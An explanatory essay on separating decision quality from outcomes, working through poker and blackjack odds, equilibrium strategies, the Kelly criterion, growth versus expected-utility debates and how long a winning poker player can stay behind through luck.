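# Why an optimal strategy can lose money: luck, small samples and the judging of decisions

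## Good decisions and good outcomes

A sound decision can turn out badly and a careless one can turn out well, because people choosing under uncertainty only partly control the outcome. Anyone who judges decisions only by their results will therefore sometimes punish good judgement and reward bad. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well when the consequences are uncertain, treat this as elementary. It is harder to apply than to state because results are usually the easiest thing to observe, and a long enough run of them does carry information about the person who produced it. Poker is a convenient example because anyone can calculate the odds once the cards are face up, the stakes are money, and players face similar choices thousands of times.

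### One hand of poker

Two players of Texas hold'em each bet all they have, 100 big blinds, before the dealer turns over any of the five shared cards. (A big blind is a fixed forced bet that players use as a unit of money.) One player holds a pair of aces and the other a pair of kings. The aces win about 82 times in 100, but in this hand the dealer turns over a third king, and the player with the aces loses all 100 big blinds.

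The *outcome* is what happened after the choice, including the effect of luck. In this case it was a loss of 100 big blinds. *Decision quality* is how good the choice was given what the chooser knew, or could have known, when making it. By that standard, the player with the aces was right to put the money in whatever the opponent held, because no other starting hand is a favourite against a pair of aces.

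The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.82 × 100 − 0.18 × 100, or +64 big blinds. The player wins or loses 100 on any single hand, but would make an average of about 64 per hand over a great many repetitions. The *standard deviation* is the usual size of the gap between a single result and the expected value. A win is 36 big blinds above the expected value and a loss is 164 below it. Squaring each gap, weighting the squares by their probabilities and adding them up gives the *variance*, a word poker players also use loosely for luck. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, √(0.82 × 36² + 0.18 × 164²), or about 77 big blinds. So even in a spot this favourable, the usual gap is larger than the expected profit.

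Two bets can have the same expected value but different spreads. In Clearer Thinking's *Two things shape the course of your life* (2024), a podcast interview, the former professional poker player Annie Duke compares a coin flip that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails with a gift of 50 cents per flip. Both are worth 50 cents on average, but the gift has a standard deviation of zero and the coin flip has one of $1.50. Duke adds that the spread matters when the stake is large, so someone whose whole wealth is $1,000 should not bet all of it on that coin, even though the odds are good. Expected value is therefore the main factor in judging a decision when the stakes are small relative to what the chooser can afford to lose, but when they are larger, the spread must be considered too.

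A strategy with a high expected value can still lose more often than it wins, because expected value also depends on the size of the gains and losses. Mauboussin's *More Than You Know*, a book on investing, describes the opposite case, a stock with a 75% chance of rising 1% and a 25% chance of falling 10%. The buyer makes money three times in four but loses 1.75% on average.

The player with the kings is harder to judge. Against aces, the bet was worth −64 big blinds, and the player won by luck. But the player could not see the aces. Suppose, for simplicity, that the opponent would have staked 100 big blinds only with aces, queens or jacks, each equally likely. Kings win about 18% of the time against aces and about 82% against either of the lower pairs, so roughly 61% overall. Given what the player could know, the bet was therefore worth about +21 big blinds, and both players may have decided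 well. Whether the player with the kings did depends on how accurate that guess about the opponent's habits was, not on the king that fell on the table.

In poker, a *hand* is one deal played until the pot is awarded, though the word also means the cards a player holds. The *big blind* is a bet that one player must post before seeing any cards. Players count money in big blinds because the size of the bet varies from game to game. For example, 100 big blinds is $200 in a game with a $2 big blind and $2,000 in a game with a $20 one. A *win rate* is a player's average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands, written bb/100. Someone who is 500 big blinds ahead after 10,000 hands has a win rate of 5 bb/100. For that player, the difference between winning and losing the one hand with aces is 200 big blinds, which equals the average earnings of 4,000 hands.

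The *rake* is the share of each pot that the operator keeps. Without it, poker only moves money between players, and the expected values of +64 and −64 cancel. If the operator takes 2 big blinds from this pot, the aces are worth about +62.4 and the kings about −64.4. The players together lose 2 big blinds whoever wins. Because of the rake, a player who is slightly better than the others can still lose money over time.

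### The four combinations

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its outcome, which gives four cases. Mauboussin reproduces a grid of these cases by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, who write about decision making. Their names for the cases appear below, with examples from driving.

| Decision | Outcome | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Deserved success | A sober, careful driver gets home safely |
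| Good | Bad | Bad break | Another car runs a red light and hits the sober driver |
| Bad | Good | Dumb luck | A drunk driver gets home safely |
| Bad | Bad | Poetic justice | A drunk driver hits a parked car |

Most trips by drunk drivers probably end without a crash. Driving drunk is still a bad decision, even for someone who has arrived safely a hundred times, because the driver takes on a higher chance of something terrible in return for very little.

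Mauboussin retells a purer example of dumb luck from Paul DePodesta, a former baseball executive, who watched a blackjack player ask for another card on a total of seventeen. Any total above 21 loses at once. Unless the seventeen included an ace, which can count as 1 or 11, nine of the thirteen card ranks would have taken the player over. The dealer dealt a four, making 21, and said "Nice hit." Mauboussin comments that a casino would love all its customers to bet that way.

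The statistician Mark Otto uses nearly the same grid in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). He calls a good decision with a bad outcome a "bad beat", the poker term for losing as a strong favourite. Otto thinks dumb luck, a bad decision with a good outcome, is the most harmful of the four combinations, because people are rewarded before anyone notices what was wrong with the choice, and then repeat it.

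Otto also gives a case that is hard to sort. In a dry year with low duck counts, a model used to advise American regulators on hunting seasons recommended another liberal season, partly because the managers would learn a lot from a heavy harvest in a poor year. The technical team accepted the recommendation. It learned afterwards that none of the regulatory teams had taken its full season, which had eased the pressure on the birds. Otto leaves open whether the technical team decided well or was lucky. The grid is only as useful as one's ability to judge a decision without looking at the result, which is often difficult outside card games.

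### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is much older than the terms now used for it. In *Logic*, a French handbook of reasoning from 1662, Arnauld and Nicole complained that people who buy lottery tickets think about the size of the prize and forget how unlikely it is. They proposed weighing gains and losses together with their probabilities. In their example, ten players each stake one crown and one of them takes everything. Each player stands to win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times likelier to lose, so the game is fair. In modern terms, the expected value is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. They added that the organiser of a lottery usually keeps a tenth of the fund, a fee now called a rake, which makes the game a losing one for every player. In the ten-player game, the winner would then gain eight crowns instead of nine, and every ticket would cost its buyer a tenth of a crown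 on average.

Elsewhere in the same book, Arnauld and Nicole described judging decisions by events as a fault "often condemned but rarely avoided". They wrote that people blame someone who chose prudently for consequences that came from chance, the malice of others or something nobody could have foreseen. They compared these people, who always manage to find imprudence behind a failure, to astrologers, who always find the position of the stars that produced an event once they know it has happened.

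The modern profession of decision analysis dates from the 1960s. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), the engineer Ronald Howard coined the name after someone at a seminar for General Electric executives asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard published a paper under that name in 1966. His colleagues later built a management method around the phrase "decision quality". Unlike the definition above, theirs also covers getting an organisation to commit to acting on its choice.

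By the 1980s, it was common in the field to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point. In their textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) conclude that punishing someone for a good decision that turned out badly makes no more sense than rewarding someone for a bad decision that turned out well. They add that many routine decisions involve little uncertainty, and in those cases it is not unreasonable to take a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision.

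Poker players reached the same idea through their own losses. David Sklansky wrote in *The Theory of Poker* that players earn something on every bet they make with the odds in their favour, whether they win or lose it. By that measure, the player with the aces earned 64 big blinds and lost 164 to bad luck, and some methods of scoring play do this calculation for every such hand. Players call the opposite habit, judging a decision by how it turned out, "resulting". Annie Duke, who had studied cognitive psychology before turning professional, popularised the word outside poker with *Thinking in Bets* (2018). She recalls that when she was starting out, more experienced players warned her against changing her strategy just because a few hands had gone badly.

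Duke's leading example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl. The Seattle Seahawks were four points behind with 26 seconds left and stood one yard from the goal line. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass when nearly everyone expected a run. New England intercepted it and won, and newspapers called Carroll's decision the worst call in the history of the game. Duke points out that none of the 66 passes thrown from the one-yard line that season had been intercepted, and that the interception rate over the previous fifteen seasons was about 2%. An incomplete pass would have left Seattle time for two more plays. These figures show that the result was unlucky, but judging whether a pass was better than a run would take an estimate of Seattle's chance of winning after each call. Duke's complaint that hardly any of the critics tried to make that comparison seems fair.

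She reports something similar from her work with executives. When she asks them for their best and worst decisions of the past year, they always name their best and worst results. One chief executive said his worst decision was firing his company's president, because the search for a successor had gone badly. Yet before the firing, the company had compared itself with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered splitting the job, and the other executives in the room agreed that the choice had been reasonable. This evidence is only anecdotal. If good decisions improve the odds at all, a person's best results should follow good decisions more often than not, so even a clear-headed executive's lists of decisions and results would overlap somewhat, though a complete overlap looks suspicious.

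### When results do carry information

Outcomes can still be useful evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey name two proper uses for them, one of which applies when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A bad result then makes it somewhat more likely that there were visible warning signs, which is a reason to hold an inquiry after a space-shuttle accident. This reason does not apply if the judge already has all the information the decision maker had. A judge who still rates the decision lower because of the result shows outcome bias, which psychologists have since measured in many experiments.

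The other use is learning about odds that nobody knows yet. A person who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the share of red cards with each draw. If the deck is ordinary and each card goes back before the next draw, there is nothing to learn, because the share is already known. Duke's coin is like the ordinary deck. In Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she says that she would be right to take the $2-to-$1 flip even if she lost the next ten in a row, which has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening with a fair coin. She adds that most real decisions are more like flipping a coin that no one has examined.

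The number of results also matters. In the same interview, Duke says she can learn little about a driver from one car accident but a good deal from fifteen in a year. The game matters too, because a chess player who loses has almost certainly made a mistake and can look for it, while a poker player who loses a hand may have played it perfectly.

A poker strategy, meaning a plan for what to do in every situation a player could face, is much more like the unexamined coin than the hand with aces, because no one can list all the situations and work out the value of each by hand. Players therefore rely on their results, which raises three problems. First, it is not obvious what it means to call a strategy the best available if it loses money. Second, it is not obvious how many hands, bets or patients it takes to tell a good strategy from a poor one despite luck. Third, people can misread the results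 because they judge choices by how they turned out and may remember their wins better than their losses.

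## Three ways a strategy can be optimal without being profitable

An optimal strategy is the one that does best by a stated standard among the strategies available, and there are three ways it can fail to be profitable. Every available strategy may lose money, in which case the optimal one loses least. The standard may be something other than profit, such as safety against a clever opponent. And a strategy that maximises expected value can still leave nearly everyone who follows it poorer. Ordinary bad luck is a separate matter, though it can also keep a winning strategy at a loss for a long time.

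### The best play in a losing game

In casino blackjack, each player bets against a dealer who works for the house. The rules, and therefore the odds, vary between casinos. *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* (van der Genugten, 1997) analyses the Dutch version, in which the dealer uses six packs shuffled together. Each player bets, receives two cards and sees one of the dealer's. Face cards count as 10 and an ace as 1 or 11. The player draws cards one at a time and may stop whenever they like, but loses immediately on passing 21. The dealer then must draw on 16 or less and stop on 17 or more. The higher total wins an amount equal to the bet, and if the totals are equal, the player gets the bet back. An ace with a ten-value card, called blackjack, pays one and a half times the bet. A player may also split a pair into two hands by adding a second bet, or double the bet on certain totals in exchange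 for exactly one more card.

Players act before the dealer, so a player who goes over 21 loses even if the dealer would have gone over too. Most of the casino's advantage comes from this rule.

*Basic strategy* is a table that gives the best play for every combination of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card, ignoring cards dealt in earlier hands. Many of its entries are choices between two losing plays. With a total of 14 against a dealer's seven, drawing loses an average of 0.321 of the bet and stopping loses 0.475, so the player should draw. With 16 against a ten, drawing loses 0.575 and stopping 0.576. The mistake of drawing on 17 with no ace counted as 11, which the blackjack player in Paul DePodesta's story probably made, costs between 0.055 and 0.52 of the bet compared with stopping, depending on the dealer's card.

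The *house edge* is the average share of each bet that the casino keeps. Van der Genugten simulated 50 million runs through the six packs, or about 490 million deals, and found a house edge of 0.0054 against basic strategy at a full table. A player who makes 1,000 bets of 10 guilders therefore loses 54 guilders on average, over 20 hours at the usual pace of about 50 deals an hour. A player who copies the dealer's rule and never splits or doubles loses about 564 guilders over the same bets. One who always stops on 12 or more, to avoid any risk of going over 21, loses about 804. Basic strategy avoids roughly nine-tenths of these losses but still loses money.

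Not playing avoids the loss, so if it counts as a strategy and money is the only standard, it beats basic strategy by 54 guilders. Basic strategy is optimal for someone who has already decided to play, perhaps for fun, and bets the same amount every time.

A strategy can become profitable if the player may vary the bets. In *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One*, Thorp (1961) used a computer to find the best play for American rules and a single pack. With a full pack, the player lost an average of 0.21% of the bet, compared with the 0.62% calculated by an earlier team using desk calculators. Thorp then repeated the calculation for packs with some cards missing and found that the player has an advantage of 3.29% when all four fives are gone. A player who bets the minimum until the fives are gone and a large amount after that therefore wins on average, although the opportunity arises in only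 about 3.5% to 10% of deals.

Van der Genugten estimated that in the Dutch game, a player who always bets one unit loses about 0.005 units per deal with basic strategy and about 0.004 with perfect use of the cards already seen. With bets that range from 1 to 50 units, the same two ways of playing gain about 0.08 and 0.11 units per deal. Nearly all the profit comes from betting more when the remaining cards are favourable. Casinos can prevent this by reshuffling the cards after every deal. Holland Casino was testing machines that do this, and if the shuffling is thorough, earlier cards give no information about later ones and every way of playing loses.

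### A strategy that only guarantees breaking even

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner $1 and a tie pays nothing. A player who chooses each throw at random, with a one-third chance for each, earns nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock. The player wins $1 with paper, loses $1 with scissors and ties with rock, and each happens a third of the time.

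In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability earns zero on average against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then rock earns *s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s* and scissors earns *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so an equal mix of the three also averages zero. When both players choose this way, neither can gain by switching, which makes random play an *equilibrium strategy*.

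Someone who spots the opponent's habit can do better. Against an opponent who always throws rock, always throwing paper wins $1 a round. In a milder example from an MIT OpenCourseWare poker lecture, the opponent throws rock half the time and scissors the other half. Always throwing rock then wins half the rounds and ties the rest, for an average of 50 cents a round. Departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes is called *exploitative play*.

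If a host charges each player 5 cents a round, the random player loses an average of 5 cents a round against any opponent, or $50 over 1,000 rounds. Random play is still an equilibrium strategy because the fee is the same whatever anyone throws. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching. The player who has noticed that the opponent always throws rock still makes 95 cents a round.

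Equilibrium strategies in poker are far more complicated, but the MIT lecture includes a game small enough to solve by hand. Rose and Colin each put $50 into the pot. Rose looks at one card from a full pack and wins a showdown only if it is a spade. She may bet another $100 or give up. If she bets, Colin may call by matching the $100 or fold and let her take the pot.

At equilibrium, Rose bets every spade and bluffs with half as many non-spades. When she bets, Colin must risk $100 to win $200, and one bet in three is a bluff, so calling and folding are worth the same to him. He calls half the time, which makes bluffing and giving up worth the same to Rose. She averages +$100 with a spade and −$50 without one, and since only a quarter of the cards are spades, she loses an average of $12.50 a hand. The game has no fee, and Rose loses despite playing an equilibrium strategy because the rules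 put her role at a disadvantage.

The table gives Rose's average result per hand for three ways of playing against three kinds of Colin.

| Rose's strategy | Colin never calls | Colin calls half the time | Colin always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet spades and bluff at the equilibrium rate | −$12.50 | −$12.50 | −$12.50 |
| Bet spades and never bluff | −$25 | −$12.50 | $0 |
| Bet every card | +$50 | −$12.50 | −$75 |

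If Colin never calls, Rose should bet every card and make $50 a hand. But if he catches on and starts to call every time, she loses $75. The equilibrium strategy protects Rose from that loss but earns her nothing extra from Colin's mistakes. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Igor Kurganov describes the same trade-off in real games, where anyone who adjusts to an opponent's mistake becomes exploitable. Kurganov adjusts less against players who seem as good as he is or better. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after watching the opponents for a while.

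In two-player poker, the players take turns in the good and bad seats, so an equilibrium strategy averages at least zero before the rake. It can also earn more than zero, because some mistakes lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. In Rose's game, giving up with a spade would be such a mistake. Cepheus, a University of Alberta program, plays a two-player form of hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win no more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it, or 0.1 bb/100. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees an average of at least zero, because one player's mistake can cost a second player money and benefit a third.

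The rake has the same effect as the host's fee. Suppose two players both play at equilibrium and the operator takes an average of 0.1 big blinds per hand from their pots. Each loses 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). If one of them finds a weaker opponent whose mistakes against equilibrium play are worth 3 bb/100, that player still loses 2 bb/100. Exploiting the same opponent for 8 bb/100 would leave a profit of 3 bb/100. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a serious player may choose a strategy that can itself be exploited over an equilibrium strategy.

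Because the rake depends on the pot, it also changes the equilibrium somewhat. A player who folds early usually pays no rake, so hands that would be barely worth playing without it are better folded. Such adjustments may not be enough to overcome the house's share. In LA Blackjack, players take turns as the banker and bet against each other, while the house collects a percentage of all bets. According to *Why the Player Never Wins in the Long Run at LA Blackjack* (2019), no player can develop a profitable strategy, even by varying the bets.

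### A favourable bet that ruins most people who repeat it

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) discusses a fair coin that adds 50% to a gambler's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The expected gain per toss is 5%, so this game, unlike blackjack, favors the gambler. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on every toss.

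A gambler who starts with $100 has $225 after two heads, $90 after one head and one tail in either order, or $36 after two tails. The mean of these four equally likely results is $110.25, which is growth of 5% per toss. Yet three of the four leave the gambler with less than $100. A head and a tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who gets equal numbers of each loses 10% for every pair.

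After 100 tosses, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting wealth, while the median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times. A gambler needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. If a thousand people start with $100 each, their expected average wealth is about $13,000, but a typical member has 52 cents. More than nine-tenths of the mean comes from runs with 65 heads or more, which occur fewer than twice in 1,000 tries on average.

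The trouble comes from staking everything each time. Suppose the gambler instead stakes $1 on every toss, winning 50 cents or losing 40, with enough money in reserve to cover the losses. After 100 tosses, the expected profit is $5, and the gambler is ahead with 45 or more heads, which happens about 86% of the time. Because the stake is fixed, wins and losses add up, and the average result per toss settles towards the expected value. If the gambler stakes everything, each toss multiplies wealth, so the changes in its logarithm add up instead. The average change is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 a toss. As the number of tosses grows, wealth almost certainly shrinks at an average rate of about 5% a toss.

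### The Kelly stake

A gambler who wants to profit from the coin without being ruined can stake part of the total each time. If the fraction is *f*, wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5*f* on heads and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.4*f* on tails. The long-run growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*).

Expected log wealth is highest where its slope is zero, which means 0.5/(1 + 0.5*f*) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4*f*). Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.2*f* = 0.4 + 0.2*f*, so *f* = 0.25 and the gambler should stake a quarter of current wealth on each toss. One head and one tail together then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so after 100 tosses the median gambler has 1.0125⁵⁰ ≈ 1.86 times the starting amount.

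| Share of wealth staked on each toss | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 times | 1.86 times | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 times | 1 time | 46% |
| 100% | 131 times | 0.005 times | 14% |

Larger stakes always raise the mean. Above 25% they lower the median, and above 50% they make the typical gambler poorer.

This rule is the *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly published in 1956, according to *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake, the best fraction to stake is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. A more general version in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon’s Information Theory and Applications* divides the expected gain per unit staked by the product of the possible loss and the possible win. For the coin above, this gives 0.05/(0.4 × 0.5), the same 25% as before.

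People don't seem to find the rule by themselves. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) told 61 people that a simulated coin came up heads 60% of the time, then gave them $25 each and half an hour to bet on it. Most were students of economics or finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to $250, a limit they learned about only when they came close to it. The Kelly stake is 20% of the balance, always on heads. In simulations, players who staked a constant 10% to 20% reached the limit about 95% of the time.

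Only 21% of the real players reached it. Another 28% lost practically everything, and a third finished with less than the $25 they started with. The coin landed heads on 59.6% of the 7,253 flips, so it doesn't explain these losses. Eighteen players bet their whole balance on a single flip at some point. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so often were most likely to do it after a string of heads. Many players also varied the size of their bets erratically, and some bet more after losses. The average bet was 15% of the balance, which would have been sensible if the players had bet that amount consistently.

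The group was small and was playing with money it had just been given, and some of the recklessness may have come from boredom or curiosity. Haghani and Dewey also acknowledge that the Kelly stake was not exactly right for a game with a limit. But the bankruptcies are hard to explain as bad luck. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't seem to help two of them, one of whom broke even after about 100 flips.

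Without the limit, a player in the experiment would maximise expected money by staking everything on heads each time. Over the 300 or so flips that fit into half an hour, this would give an expected final balance of about $14 trillion trillion, but a single tail would lose it all. The chance of 300 heads in a row is below one in 10⁶⁶. With the Kelly stake, the mean final balance is about $3.2 million and the median is $10,504.

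### Growth or expected utility

Kelly's formula gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Economists and physicists have argued for decades about whether people should want that.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) lists among the merits of Kelly's method that it gives the highest median wealth and reaches distant goals in the least time. He also lists as a drawback that it recommends extremely large bets when the odds look very good for a short time.

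In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann (2014) make the more fundamental objection that an expected value averages over many parallel gamblers, whereas a person has only one life and can't collect the others' winnings. They propose judging a gamble by the average growth of wealth over time. This gives Kelly's rule for bets that multiply wealth and ordinary expected value for bets that add or subtract fixed amounts.

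Most economists use *expected utility* instead. Utility measures how much a person values each level of wealth, and the person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed something like this in 1738 to deal with the St Petersburg game. In that game, someone tosses a coin until the first head appears, and the prize doubles with every extra toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would give up everything they own to play. Bernoulli suggested that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

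With logarithmic utility, the expected utility of the 50%/40% coin is the growth rate above plus a constant, so both standards recommend staking 25%. Peters himself points out in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that the two calculations are mathematically equivalent and differ in the reason given for them. Other utility functions give other answers. Someone more cautious, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake about 12% of their wealth. Their median wealth after 100 tosses is about 1.59 times the starting amount, which is a little lower than with the Kelly stake, but their wealth swings less. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything.

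The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the growth standard applies one taste for risk to everybody. In *The backward art of investing money*, he wrote that only people with logarithmic utility should invest for the fastest long-run growth. Given enough time, a Kelly investor will almost certainly end up richer than anyone who consistently stakes a different fraction, but Samuelson didn't accept that the more probable winner is always the better choice. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) pointed out that few people would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, although accepting would probably leave them better off than refusing.

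Always choosing the option that will probably pay more can also produce circular preferences. Suppose option X wins $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $100, Y pays nothing, and Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise wins $100. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time, because X does better only when it wins $1 and Z loses $1.

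Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticize the growth standard in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. In their example, a person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance that it divides wealth by 10 to the power of 200,000. B leaves the person with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, and virtually anyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare disaster is so extreme on a logarithmic scale.

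Over tens of thousands of rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen, so the growth rate does describe B's eventual result, but the example shows that this may come much later than the person has any reason to care about. The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes the same way. An economist can avoid the problem by choosing another utility function, and Peters sees that freedom as a weakness of the theory. In his 2011 article he complains that people can abuse the arbitrariness of utility to justify reckless behaviour. Under expected utility theory, it is rational for someone who values every dollar equally to keep staking everything on the 50%/40% coin until almost nothing is left.

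Growth can also be judged by more than one standard. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth rate by its standard deviation. For a coin that wins 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% under Kelly's rule, but under this measure it is best not to bet.

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues (2021) had people choose between gambles that either added to their money or multiplied it. Their choices looked close to maximising logarithmic utility when the gambles multiplied money and close to maximising expected value when they added to it, as Peters' theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the experiment. Ten randomly chosen rounds out of the 312 in each treatment decided the payment, so nobody could work out what a single choice was worth. The multiplying gambles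 were also harder to assess, which might by itself have made people more cautious. Even without these problems, the finding would do little to show how people ought to choose.

On the whole, the growth standard seems to describe correctly what will happen to someone who keeps staking a fixed share of their wealth, which expected value alone describes very badly. It seems weaker as a rule for everyone, because it doesn't specify how much risk a person should accept along the way or account for how long they can wait.

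### One bet or a hundred

An obvious reason to care about expected value is that results average out over the long run, but many choices come only once. Samuelson's 1963 article began with a lunch at which he offered colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying that the $100 loss would hurt more than the $200 gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets, feeling virtually sure of coming out ahead. The 100 bets have an expected profit of $5,000 and lose money only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer, which happens about 1 time in 2,300.

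Samuelson called this reasoning a "fallacy of large numbers". Suppose a person would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth that the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, whatever the results, that person would refuse the last one, and so would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same argument, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none. More bets make a loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss, here to $10,000.

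The argument depends on the person refusing a single bet at every level of wealth from $10,000 below their current level to $20,000 above it. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be acceptable if the person would take single bets once richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that people who become less cautious about a bet of a given size as they get richer generally need more wealth to accept a larger number of bets. With utility of −1 divided by wealth, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $500 would therefore take one bet and turn down eleven, which supports Samuelson's conclusion but not his step-by-step proof.

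These thresholds are also very low. A salaried scholar would presumably have been far above them, so ordinary caution about total wealth doesn't explain why the colleague refused even one bet. The colleague attributed the refusal to how the loss would feel. For someone in that position, it was probably sensible to take 100 bets and a mistake to refuse one.

Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Splitting a risk into small independent parts makes it safer, and insurance companies protect their owners this way by giving each of them a small share of many risks. Anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough, because over small changes in wealth each dollar is worth nearly the same.

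The simplest reason why expected value should guide a choice made only once is that a bet that is small relative to a person's wealth is worth almost its expected value, even without repetition. Samuelson's single bet offers an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, so its expected value is $50. To someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000, it is worth about $49.88. To someone with the same utility and only $200, it is worth nothing, because losing half of that wealth is exactly as bad as doubling it is good.

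For large stakes, the argument has to use utility instead of money. Doctor and colleagues stress that expected utility doesn't need averages over time or over other people. Its best-known justifications, by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage, start from conditions on consistent choice. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A, and someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of some third result. A person who meets such conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, even in a single decision. Critics can reject the conditions, but not on the grounds that a choice happens only once.

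How much a bet is worth to a poker player depends on the player's total wealth. For a player with logarithmic utility and 5,000 big blinds, staking 100 on aces against kings is worth about 63.4 big blinds, slightly less than its expected value of 64. If the player owned only those 100 big blinds, Kelly's rule would limit the stake to 64, so putting in all 100 would be a mistake by that standard, even with the best starting hand.

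## How long a winning strategy can go on losing

A player can have a profitable strategy, follow it faithfully, stake a sensible share of their money and still be behind after months of play. The chance of this depends on the player's win rate, how much their results vary and how many hands they have played.

### The chance of being behind

Suppose we divide a player's hands into blocks of 100. Let *μ* be the win rate, meaning the average profit per block, and *σ* the standard deviation of one block's result. After *n* blocks, the expected total is *nμ*. The variances of independent results add, so the total has variance *nσ*² and standard deviation *σ*√*n*. Playing four times as many hands therefore quadruples the expected profit but only doubles the typical swing from luck, which is why a winning player eventually gets ahead.

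The sum of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, as long as no single result dominates. Breaking even is *nμ* below the centre of this curve. Dividing that distance by *σ*√*n* gives *μ*√*n*/*σ* standard deviations, so the chance of being behind is

Φ(−*μ*√*n*/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations from its centre. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

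Over 10,000 hands (*n* = 100), a player who wins 5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 80 has an expected profit of 500 big blinds, with a standard deviation of 800. Breaking even is 0.625 standard deviations below the expected profit, so the player has a 27% chance of being behind. The table gives this chance for three win rates.

| Hands played | Wins 2.5 bb/100 | Wins 5 bb/100 | Wins 10 bb/100 |
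|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 27% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 2.4% | under 0.01% |

In *Variance*, the professional poker player Phil Galfond considers someone who plays 16 hours a week in a casino at 30 hands an hour, or about 25,000 hands a year. If this player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 70, they have a 13% chance of losing money over a year and a 2.5% chance of losing money over three years.

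Some players try to avoid losing years by turning down risky bets. If this cut the standard deviation to 50 without lowering the win rate, the chance of a losing year would fall from 13% to 5.7%. But the risky bets were profitable, and if giving them up lowered the win rate to 2 bb/100, as Galfond guesses, the chance would rise to 26%. Since the formula depends only on the ratio of *μ* to *σ*, cautious play makes losing years rarer as long as the win rate stays above about 3.6 bb/100, though it still earns less on average. Doubling the win rate to 10 bb/100 with the original standard deviation would reduce the chance to 1.2%.

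The formula applies to a single moment chosen in advance. A player who checks the total every day will see it return to zero more often than the table suggests. *Small drift limit theorems for random walks* (Schulte-Geers and Stadje, 2016) studies totals that grow by random steps with a small positive average. Its results imply that the last visit to zero comes after an average of *σ*²/*μ*² blocks, which is 25,600 hands for the player with a win rate of 5 and a standard deviation of 80. On average, the player is behind for half that time, or 12,800 hands.

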